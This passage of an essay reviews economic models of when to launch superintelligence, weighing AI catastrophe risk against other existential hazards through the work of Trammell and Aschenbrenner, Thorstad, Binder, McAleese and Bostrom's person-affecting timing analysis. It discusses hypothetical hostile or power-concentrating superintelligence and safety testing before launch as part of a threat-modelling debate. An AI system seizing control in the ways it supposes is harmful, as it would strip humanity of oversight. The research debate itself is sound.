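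δ = *k* *A*^α *x*^β,

where *k* is a constant. More advanced technology raises the hazard by itself, and a lower *x* reduces it. The sacrifice might take the form of spending on pandemic detection or a ban on a profitable but dangerous process.

A poor society consumes everything it can produce, because extra consumption is very valuable to it and it has less to lose in a catastrophe. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and it has more to lose. At some point it begins to give up consumption for safety, and the risk of catastrophe peaks and then falls. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve. Faster growth shortens the rise and brings the safer period forward.

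Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate the model with growth of 2% a year and a present hazard of 0.1%, ten times the middle estimate used here. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then begins to fall, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. So even if only long-term survival mattered, hurrying to gain ten years would not be worthwhile if it added more than about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of immediate catastrophe. By their formula, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

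### What the result depends on

The exponent β must be larger than α, so that a society could reduce the hazard by holding its consumption steady and spending all its extra output on safety. Otherwise, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero, and the speed of growth makes no difference.

**Extra consumption has to lose value quickly.** If γ, which measures how quickly, is above 1, each doubling of consumption adds less to welfare than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling. If γ is 1 or below, even the best policy leaves no chance of surviving for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, in line with common estimates, but economists usually base those estimates on ordinary choices about work and money, not on choices about extinction.

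**Governments have to respond well.** The planner in the model doesn't need to care much about the distant future, but has to weigh safety against consumption sensibly given its discount rate. Real governments may do much worse, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research that finds present policy far from optimal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the turn towards safety. More encouragingly, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy can count as a shift to safety. But people can see climate damage while there is still time to respond, whereas a novel pathogen or a hostile AI might give no such warning.

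Faster progress can raise the risk of catastrophe if safety measures don't keep pace. In one example, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so the hazard is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows like the square root of time, the chance of long-term survival is about 14%. If it grows like time to the power of 1.5, catastrophe is certain. This resembles Bostrom's worry that inventions will outpace institutions.

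The result also changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than having them, which is called a step risk. Suppose scientists have to perform a hundred experiments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilization. The total risk is about 9.5% whether the experiments take ten years or twenty. It rises with speed if hurried experiments are more dangerous, and falls with speed if running experiments at the same time makes them cheaper to protect. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases can cover many laboratories at once, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

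In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) look for the growth rate that minimizes total risk and conclude that it is typically positive and may well be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains why this safest rate can also be finite. If experiments become disproportionately dangerous as their pace rises, the added risk from running them faster will at some point cancel the gain from leaving a dangerous state sooner. Each side in the dispute about haste therefore has to say whether AI research is moving slower or faster than the safest rate, which the economic model cannot determine without evidence about AI itself.

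Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. Growth helps in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. A laboratory that drops precautions to finish sooner in effect raises *x*, which increases the hazard at every level of technology.

### Whether the danger will pass

Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. On this view, existential risk is high now but will fall permanently to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The argument for hurrying towards safety depends on something like this being true.

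*High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, mainly challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but its arithmetic also applies to the argument for haste. If the risk stays at 20% a century forever, the expected future is worth only four more centuries like this one, compared with nearly a thousand if it stays at 0.1%. Someone who thinks present risk is very high can therefore expect a vast future only if they also think the risk will later fall a long way.

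The drop in risk would also have to come soon. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on protection, but the second will almost certainly die anyway. In his model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries like the present if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% a century, but less than half a century if the danger lasts twenty centuries.

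Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk are weak. If powerful new technologies made the present dangerous, more powerful ones should make the future worse. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad asks how this would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude. World unity, for instance, would make governments care about everyone's survival, but a government that already cares about 5% of the world's people would then care about at most twenty times as many.

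He considers the economic argument one of the best, but criticizes the version in *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020). In that version, consumption drives the danger, whereas most people who fear extinction worry about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. Because safety anywhere benefits everyone, each country has a reason to let others pay for it.

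Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their later model withstands his criticism. They are right about consumption, because technology itself raises the hazard in the new equation. Their reply is less convincing about dangerous safety research, because they assume that sacrifices always reduce the hazard. They list the problem of poor policy among the limits of their result.

Space settlement raises a similar dispute. Thorstad accepts that colonies would protect humanity from asteroids but, like one of rwallace's readers, doubts that they would stop a hostile AI. Colonies many light years apart might have time to prepare for one, but founding them would take millennia. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) suggests that humanity will need a "real game-changer" because reducing risks one at a time won't be enough.

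Humanity may be able to wait millennia for the danger to end if the risk is modest. At 1% a century, it has about an 82% chance of surviving for twenty centuries, so Thorstad's demand that the danger end quickly applies mainly to people who think the risk is very high. But people who think the risk is low also have less reason to hurry. A defender of haste has to believe both that the danger is great enough for a few years to matter and that something will soon reduce it permanently.

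AI is the most obvious candidate for ending the time of perils, though Thorstad deliberately leaves it out of his paper. A superintelligence might do this without any gradual growth in wisdom or safety spending, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. But it would have to be safe when it arrived, and an entity with that much power could also impose the permanent stagnation or prohibition that hurrying is supposed to prevent.

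## How long to wait for safer AI when waiting has its own risks

A superintelligence could end many of the dangers that could close the window, but only if it is safe when it arrives. Researchers may be able to make it safer if they take more time, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen while they work. On the impersonal view, which also counts the people who could exist in the future, the best launch date gives humanity the highest chance of avoiding both a catastrophe caused by AI and one that happens before it arrives.

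### State risk and step risk

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state and step risks to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom compares a state risk to the danger facing a soldier who keeps his head above a parapet. The longer he stands there, the more likely a sniper is to hit him. Asteroid impacts are a state risk, and so is nuclear war in a world with no authority above the great powers.

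A step risk comes from making a transition and ends when the transition does. For example, running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thought the launch of superintelligence might be like this, because the outcome would depend on what people had prepared and hardly at all on whether the machine took milliseconds or hours to surpass human abilities.

State risks are a reason to hurry if the world has a realistic chance of reaching a much safer condition. Step risks are a reason to choose whatever pace leaves people best prepared. Bostrom judged the state risk to be low, because he thought an existential catastrophe within a decade would have been very unlikely if technology had stood still at its 2014 level. He therefore thought a ten-year delay would add little risk and might greatly improve preparations. He also expected launching a superintelligence to become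 safer over several decades, since researchers had only recently recognized the problem of controlling one.

The EA Forum entry concludes too quickly that most of the danger lies in transitions. Its argument is that natural risks, which it associates with states, are very small, while man-made risks are associated with steps. But nuclear war is man-made, and its risk accumulates year by year and accounts for most of the middle estimate of the annual hazard.

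### Binder's rule

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) turns the trade-off into a formula. Let *h* be the annual hazard from everything except AI, and *p* the chance that a launch at time *t* ends in catastrophe. Binder assumes that people can launch whenever they choose, that a successful launch removes every other danger for good, and that a failed one is fatal. Humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself, so the chance of success is

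e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*).

This is the earlier product (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*), except that the chance of closure, *c*, now grows as people wait, and the danger from the technology, *d*, shrinks.

Waiting one more year exposes humanity to a further hazard of *h*. That year's hazard matters only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, so it lowers the chance of success by about *h*(1 − *p*). The benefit is the year's fall in *p*. Waiting therefore pays while

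yearly fall in *p* > *h*(1 − *p*).

In Bostrom's proportional version of the same rule, the best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing each year by a percentage equal to the background hazard.

To get a date from this, suppose that *p* starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. The yearly fall is then *rp*, and waiting stops paying when the launch risk reaches

*p** = *h* / (*h* + *r*).

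The best wait is (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀/*p**), or zero if *p*₀ is below *p**. The table uses a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls at a relative rate of 5% a year, or about one percentage point in the first year.

| Annual hazard *h* | Launch when *p* reaches | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 92 years | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 46 years | 93.6% |
| 1% | 16.7% | 3.6 years | 80.3% |
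| 2% | 28.6% | none | 80.0% |

An immediate launch gives an 80% chance of success in every row. The first year of waiting removes about one point of launch risk, but other dangers reduce the chance of success during that year. When *h* is 0.1%, the reduction is only 0.08 points. When *h* is 1%, it is 0.8 points, and even the best wait barely improves on launching immediately. When *h* is 2%, it is 1.6 points, and waiting lowers the chance of success from the start.

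In this example, immediate launch is therefore best only if the annual hazard, *h*, is above 1.25%, which is about twelve times the highest estimate for sudden catastrophes and more than a hundred times the middle one. The alternative is to argue that safety is improving very slowly. With *h* at 0.1%, the rate of improvement, *r*, would have to be below 0.4% a year instead of 5%.

The exact length of the longer waits matters little, because nobody can expect either rate to stay constant for 46 or 92 years, and most of the benefit comes early. With *h* at 0.1%, waiting 20 years raises the chance of success to 90.8%, which achieves about four-fifths of the gain from waiting the full 46 years.

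### Reasons to use a higher hazard

The true hazard could be higher than the estimates if they leave out some unknown danger. *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes Kenzi Amodei's argument that if the Great Filter is still ahead, it probably comes before superintelligence, because hostile AIs spreading through space would be visible and we see none. Bostrom's estimate of state risk would then be too low.

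One member of the group replied that the known dangers do not look nearly deadly enough, which makes it more likely that humanity has already passed the filter. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. Amodei's argument is a reason to allow for unknown dangers, but it does not give a value for *h*. It also does not show that these dangers accumulate with time, and an earlier launch can avoid them only if they do.

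A government may also use a higher *h* because it cares more about its own survival than about humanity's. In the example above, a government that thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would launch at a risk of 17%, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk fell to 2%. Binder concludes that publishing a new safety technique could increase the total danger, because it could make AI safe enough for such a government to launch while the risk was still too high to justify it.

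Publication makes matters worse only if a more cautious project would otherwise have launched first. If the government would have waited until the risk fell to 17% anyway, the new technique just lets it launch sooner, at the same risk or a lower one.

### The cost of lost time

Binder's formula gives success 46 years from now the same value as success tomorrow, which seems to leave out an enormous loss. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom supposed that each of the roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support ten billion people. Each century of delay in settling them would then lose about 10^23 possible lives, or around 10^14 a second. A utilitarian, who wants the world to contain as much well-being as possible, appears to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

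Bostrom concluded the opposite, that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If the settled future would last a billion years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. He restates in his 2026 paper that, from an impersonal perspective, even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

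In Binder's formula, the lost time would act like an extra hazard of one in a billion per year. This is 10,000 times smaller than the low estimate of *h*, so his omitting it makes no practical difference. But the essay does not favour delay for its own sake. A nuclear war that closed the window during the delay would lose the same future as a failed launch, so the hazard still counts in full.

The result also depends on expecting a very long future. If humanity could expect only a thousand good years after a successful launch, each year of delay would lose 0.1% of them, the same expected loss as from an annual hazard of 0.1%.

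### McAleese's comparison

McAleese estimated both sides of the trade-off in 2022. He guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He reasoned that the chance might have been 90% or more without any safety work. Ord's estimate of 10% for the century assumed a serious effort to reduce the risk. McAleese then guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about fifty years. He called these figures very uncertain, and he made them before ChatGPT was released.

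A year of delay adds only 0.003 points of state risk, the total he had worked out from Ord's estimates. The benefit of waiting is more than 300 times as large. Binder's rule would double the ratio, because only half of the added state risk counts when the launch has a 50% chance of failing.

McAleese suggested that humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years with only about 3% state risk, by his figures. But a delay that long would serve no purpose if fifty years of research were enough.

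The man-made step risks are much larger. McAleese took three figures from Ord for this century: 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other man-made dangers. Together they come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese therefore thought hurrying AI might reduce the total risk if these other dangers were larger than the danger from AI, or growing.

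Comparing the two totals is misleading, because a one-year delay doesn't expose the world to a century of other risks. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.08 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the one point that McAleese expected from a year of safety research.

The case for haste is stronger if the other dangers arrive all at once. Suppose a new technology with a one-off 5% risk of catastrophe will arrive in 2060, and a safe superintelligence could prevent the catastrophe. Launching the superintelligence in 2059 instead of 2061 avoids the 5% risk but gives up two points of safety progress. Launching in 2049 instead of 2051 gives up the same two points without reducing the risk, because both dates come before the new technology arrives.

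Bostrom made this argument about order in *Superintelligence*, using advanced nanotechnology as his example. Superintelligence would reduce the risk from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not reduce the risk from superintelligence, so humanity would face one dangerous step instead of two if superintelligence came first. The argument supports hurrying AI only if one expects the two technologies to arrive at about the same time. Even then, people could keep the safer order by slowing nanotechnology instead, which McAleese prefers because it doesn't take time away from AI safety research.

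### A model that favours speed

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reached a different result in *Differential technological development*, several years before McAleese. It used estimates from a 2008 Oxford conference, where participants gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. The other 14 points, spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, come to about 0.16 points a year.

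Bringing AI forward by a year would therefore leave the total risk of extinction unchanged if it increased the risk from AI by a relative 3.3%, for example from 5% to about 5.16%. The post supposed, for illustration, that twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from 5% to 2.5%, an average of 0.125 points a year. This is less than the 0.16 points a year of other risk, so under these assumptions a faster pace makes extinction less likely.

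The average understates the benefit of a short wait. If the risk falls by the same percentage each year, the first years remove more of it than the later ones, and under Binder's rule the best wait is about three years. Still, the benefit and risk of waiting are nearly equal here, whereas in McAleese's estimate they differ by a factor of at least ten, because he credited a year of research with eight times as much safety as the illustration does and assigned less risk to other dangers.

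Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the conference's estimates and assumed that participants were unusually worried about catastrophe. The assumption that risk is spread evenly over time is also weak, since dangers from future technologies are small now and will probably peak later. If AI were due in 2050 and a dangerous form of manufacturing in 2060, bringing AI forward would not reduce the risk from manufacturing. The post concluded only that the net effect of faster AI progress was unclear.

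### Estimates of the risk from AI

No agreed figure has replaced the estimates McAleese collected. In a 2014 survey, experts on average gave an 18% chance that human-level machine intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe. The median in a later survey was 5% for an extremely bad outcome. Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) put the risk at about 5% by 2070, and he later raised this to more than 10%. One critic of the draft worried that effective altruists habitually published estimates that were too low.

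In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used precedents to estimate a chance of between 5% and 60% that AI would come to control the resources humans now control, and a considerably lower chance of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

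Most of these figures can't be used directly as *p*. They give the chance of catastrophe by some date, so they allow for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence by then, and for safety research not yet done. Binder's *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, which could be much higher. McAleese corrected for this difference when he moved from Ord's 10% to his own 50%.

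The best wait varies less than people's estimates of *p* do. If safety improves at 5% a year, doubling the initial launch risk lengthens the best wait by about 14 years, and doubling a small hazard shortens it by nearly as much. With *h* at 0.1%, the best wait is about 19 years if the initial launch risk is 5%, and 78 years if it is 95%.

A very low estimate of AI risk can also justify immediate launch. If *h* is 0.1%, there is no reason to wait once the launch risk is below 2%. But forecasters who give low figures for AI usually give low figures for other dangers too. With a launch risk of 0.38% (the superforecasters' median) and *h* at 0.001% (the low estimate, which relies largely on the same group), the best wait is about 59 years. The superforecasters' view of AI therefore supports haste only when combined with someone else's higher estimate of other risks, such as pandemics or nuclear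 war.

### Dangers that survive a successful launch

Binder assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove every other hazard. If it removed only some of them, only those should count in *h*, because people would face the rest whether AI arrived early or late. In the example with a 20% launch risk, if *h* is 1% and a successful launch would remove only half of it, the best wait rises from under four years to about sixteen.

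Open Philanthropy thought that advanced AI might greatly reduce the danger from biological weapons while nuclear weapons kept much of their destructive power. Bostrom expected superintelligence to end war and dangerous technological competition mainly if it formed a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level. If several rival states each had a safe AI, much of the risk of nuclear war might remain, and so might most of the hazard in the middle estimate.

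Strangely, the assumption also implies that launching at some point is always better than never launching, however dangerous the launch. If the hazard never falls below some fixed level, the chance of surviving without superintelligence eventually drops to zero. If safety research had stopped making progress, the best time to launch would be now, even with a 99% risk.

This follows only if superintelligence alone can lower the hazard. Suppose treaties, vaccines and better government could reduce all future state risk to a total of 5%. A civilization that never launched superintelligence would then have a 95% chance of surviving, and a launch with a 20% risk would be a bad gamble unless the benefits that only superintelligence could bring justified it.

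### Whether waiting makes AI safer

A delay makes AI safer only if people use it well and conditions don't get worse in the meantime. McAleese assumed that safety would improve steadily because he thought opposing effects would roughly cancel out. Progress slows once researchers have solved the easier problems, but the number of researchers grows, and their work becomes more relevant as the design of the first superintelligence becomes clearer.

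Other changes could raise the launch risk. McAleese pointed out that a war between great powers, or even just worse relations, might turn AI development into a race. Cheaper computing could also let small groups without any safety staff build systems that at first only large, visible companies can afford. If *p* rises over time, waiting increases both the launch risk and the accumulated state risk.

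Open Philanthropy's post suggested that the relatively stable and peaceful politics of its time made developers more likely to put safety first, which was a reason to want AI early, before conditions deteriorated. In 2024, Ord judged that nuclear risk had increased, which suggests that some of this advantage has already gone. Whether waiting is still worthwhile depends on whether international relations are more likely to improve or get worse, which neither model forecasts.

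### Safety research without the advanced systems

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that controlling a superintelligence would take foresight and theoretical insight, and that trial and error would play little part. He reasoned that nobody could gain direct experience of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI ability, until it was too late. If he was right, researchers can do much of the work before advanced systems exist, and a delay in building those systems would give researchers more time to do it.

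McAleese gave more weight to experiments. Many of them require actual AI models, and researchers who choose the wrong kind of model may learn little about the systems that eventually matter. Open Philanthropy likewise acknowledged that preparation might be more effective once AI was more advanced. On this view, the timing of a delay matters. Bostrom's 2026 paper, which asks what would be best for people now alive, in many cases favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment.

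In a variation on Binder's model, the launch risk again starts at 20% and *h* is 0.1%. Safety research lowers the risk by only 1% a year before the advanced systems exist, but by 10% a year once researchers can study them. A year of delay before the systems are built therefore lowers the risk no more than about five weeks of delay afterwards. The best plan in this model is to build the systems immediately and wait about thirty years to launch them.

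Few developers would keep such valuable systems unused for thirty years while rivals caught up. Systems powerful enough to teach researchers about superintelligence might also be dangerous before anyone formally launched them. If competition allowed a pause of only one year, early delay would again be worthwhile for as long as the launch risk stayed above about 9%.

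## The argument from the lives of people now alive

For a person alive today, the window closes when they die, even if civilization survives. Someone who dies in 2050 gets no benefit from a discovery made in 2060, just as if a nuclear war had ended research. This is a separate argument for hurrying, and it requires no estimate of how likely civilization is to collapse, because nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless medicine changes radically.

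The argument depends on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children. Very few people born decades from now would therefore have existed whatever we chose, so in practice the view comes close to counting only people already alive. Someone can hold it without being selfish, since they can care about every living stranger as much as about themselves. The impersonal view also counts people who might exist later.

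### The surgery analogy

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the most detailed version of this argument. Bostrom thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and the risk adds up. Surgery could kill the patient immediately, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first.

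His first model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

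(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. The threshold is so high because success would give people 35 times as many years as they expect now, so even a chance of one in 35 is enough to break even. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the threshold drops to 33%.

### The best time to launch

The choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of waiting for AI to become safer. In the next model, people die at a constant rate until the launch and at a much lower rate after a successful one, while safety research steadily reduces the launch risk. Life expectancy is the years people can expect to live before the launch, plus the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch multiplied by the years they would then gain. It is highest after a wait of

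*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* is the continuous annual rate at which research reduces that chance. The annual death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting lowers life expectancy, so the best time to launch is now.

With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1,400 and *r* at 5%, the expression is about 3.09 times *p*₀. For a starting risk of 20%, it is 0.62, so launching immediately is best. For a starting risk of 50%, it is 1.54, and the best plan is to wait about 8.7 years and then launch with a 32% risk of killing everyone. Waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 770.

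Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch. If the starting risk is 50% and research reduces it by 90% a year, Bostrom gives a best wait of 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research reduces it by only 1% a year, the best wait is zero, because too many people would die during the wait for a small improvement in safety. At an intermediate rate of 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years.

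### Ordinary deaths in place of catastrophes

Bostrom's formula amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Since *m*₁ is tiny, this is almost *m*₀ / (*m*₀ + *r*). Binder's impersonal rule has the same form, but uses the annual hazard to civilization where this one uses ordinary mortality, 2.5% a year. The rules match because the years before the launch are few compared with 1,400. To live as long as possible, a person mainly needs to be alive at the launch and survive it, and on the impersonal view the same is true of humanity. But an individual is far more likely than humanity to die in any given year.

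The table shows how long it is best to wait when safety improves at 5% a year. The last two columns use the high and middle estimates of the annual risk of sudden catastrophes other than AI.

| Risk of launching today | People now alive (2.5% a year) | Impersonal, hazard 0.1% | Impersonal, hazard 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 19 years | 64 years |
| 20% | none | 46 years | 92 years |
| 50% | 8.7 years | 65 years | 110 years |
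| 95% | 21.5 years | 78 years | 123 years |

People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree by a century about when to launch it. Catastrophes other than AI hardly affect the person-affecting answer. Adding a 0.1% annual risk of death from such catastrophes to ordinary mortality shortens the 8.7-year wait by about half a year, so someone persuaded by this argument would hurry almost as much without that risk.

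The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but most people now alive are fairly young and will die much later. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The case for waiting one more year depends on how many people would die in that year, so 0.75% is a better value for *m*₀ in the near term. With this value, the best choice at a risk of 20% changes from launching immediately to waiting about ten years, or somewhat less because today's population will die faster as it ages. The person-affecting view still favours a much earlier launch than the impersonal one, but the case for launching immediately is weaker than the formula suggests.

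### How other assumptions change the answer

The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to several assumptions, again with safety improving at 5% a year. The second column gives the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to launch.

| Assumption | Highest risk, now or never | Launch immediately below | Wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 32% | 8.7 years |
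| Future years discounted at 3% | 44% | 23% | 15.4 years |
| Discounted, but life after AI is twice as good | 72% | 38% | 5.6 years |
| AI adds only 20 years of life | 33% | 11% | 30 years |
| People would live 80 more years without AI | 94% | 19% | 19.5 years |

Discounting cuts the 97% figure by more than half. At a rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years to about 18, so success is worth less than twice as much as the present instead of 35 times as much. Discounting can also strengthen the case for hurrying, because if life after AI would be much better than life now, impatient people want it to start sooner.

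Risk aversion lengthens the wait moderately. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which suggests that they value the first extra decades more than later ones. Using a measure of risk aversion from health economics, Bostrom finds that the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, assuming discounting, a doubled quality of life, a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by 10% a year. The risk at launch would then be about 21%.

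In a more elaborate model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists and researchers can study it directly. In one case, AGI is five years away and the launch risk starts at 50%. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the following year, and then more slowly. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending exactly when the second period of fast progress ends. Many of the other best pauses Bostrom calculates also end when a period of fast progress does, so their lengths mostly reflect how long he assumed fast progress would last. If people could also hurry AGI, the best plan would be to have it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years.

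**Safety testing** lets developers choose the launch date based on test results instead of fixing it in advance. In Bostrom's model, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the remaining risk. They launch earlier if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. Across his eight scenarios, testing shortens the average wait by up to two years in some and lengthens it by up to almost two years in others, but it improves the expected outcome by less than 4%. He attributes the small gain partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails a test.

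Giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. Old and sick people have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a safer launch. Under the basic formula, the highest acceptable risk is 66% for someone with ten years left and 24% for someone with sixty. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom says their people still have fewer years left on average, so giving them extra weight also shortens the wait.

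One version of this priority weighs against hurrying: if seventy years make a full life and further years add little, the old have little to gain from a successful launch and the young have the most to lose from a failed one. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view because people may be judging extra years by the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

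Life extension without AI would remove much of the reason to hurry. In Bostrom's example, people who became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years might prefer to launch AGI in fifty years, since most of them could expect to be alive then. A LessWrong reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change the answer so much. Replying to a similar comment, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but noted that technical progress had been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world.

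### Wealth compared with longer life

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) studies a similar choice. As Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

Suppose, for example, that the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that people currently value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. The planner should stop using the AI when another year's growth is no longer worth the risk. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare (γ = 1), the planner should stop after 40 years, at a total extinction risk of about 33%. If extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer (γ = 2), they have less reason to risk their lives for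 more of it, and the planner should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

Jones also found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers mortality. A person can have enough possessions and still want many more years to enjoy them. Bostrom's high risk thresholds likewise depend on AI greatly extending people's lives. A superintelligence that only made them rich would justify much less risk.

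### Whether future people count

The most common objection is that Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who might live later. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath willing to kill anyone who stood in the way of a goal. He pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. The 97% threshold supports his point, because any generation that applied it would have accepted a chance slightly better than one in 35 of living 1,400 years, and after a series of such gambles almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

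Bostrom replied that he thinks the person-affecting view may deserve some weight in a more complex ethical view, but that he was not defending it as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks philosophers can usefully study one part of such a view at a time. He added that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they count all possible future people equally. Habryka accepted this comparison but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

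Other readers defended the person-affecting view. One said that many altruists hold it sincerely, because it is not obvious that creating new happy people is a good deed while existing people suffer. The same reader opposed launching AI hastily, partly because it might cause suffering on a huge scale. Another objected that if every potential person counts, the living count for almost nothing beside perhaps 10^23 future lives. This second reader also doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way did not find extinction uniquely bad. But people may answer differently after considering what extinction would prevent, and those who have fewer children may still care whether anyone has descendants.

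Future people can be given weight without disregarding the interests of people now alive. A reader who rebuilt Bostrom's basic model calculated the best wait if people now alive gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety improving by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months if only the living count, and the sacrifice extends it to eleven years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk falls from about 19% to 6%. (The reader also found an error in Bostrom's table, where a wait of 14.3 years should be about 31.4.) This seems to me the most important result in the discussion, because it shows that even modest concern for future people is enough to justify a much longer wait.

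### Who would live and who would die

Several readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate that life expectancy could rise even at a high level of AI risk. Raising the figure to a million years would shorten the wait given by the timing formula only from 8.7 years to about 8.1. A much smaller figure would change the result more, as the example of 20 extra years shows.

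The average also assumes that everyone receives the benefit. One reader asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires did. World life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, which would justify almost no risk. If a tenth of humanity received the treatment, the average would still rise to 176 years, and the risk threshold for launching now rather than never would be 77%. But nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any years. Bostrom considered how age and poverty affect the best launch date, but left out most questions about who would receive the benefits.

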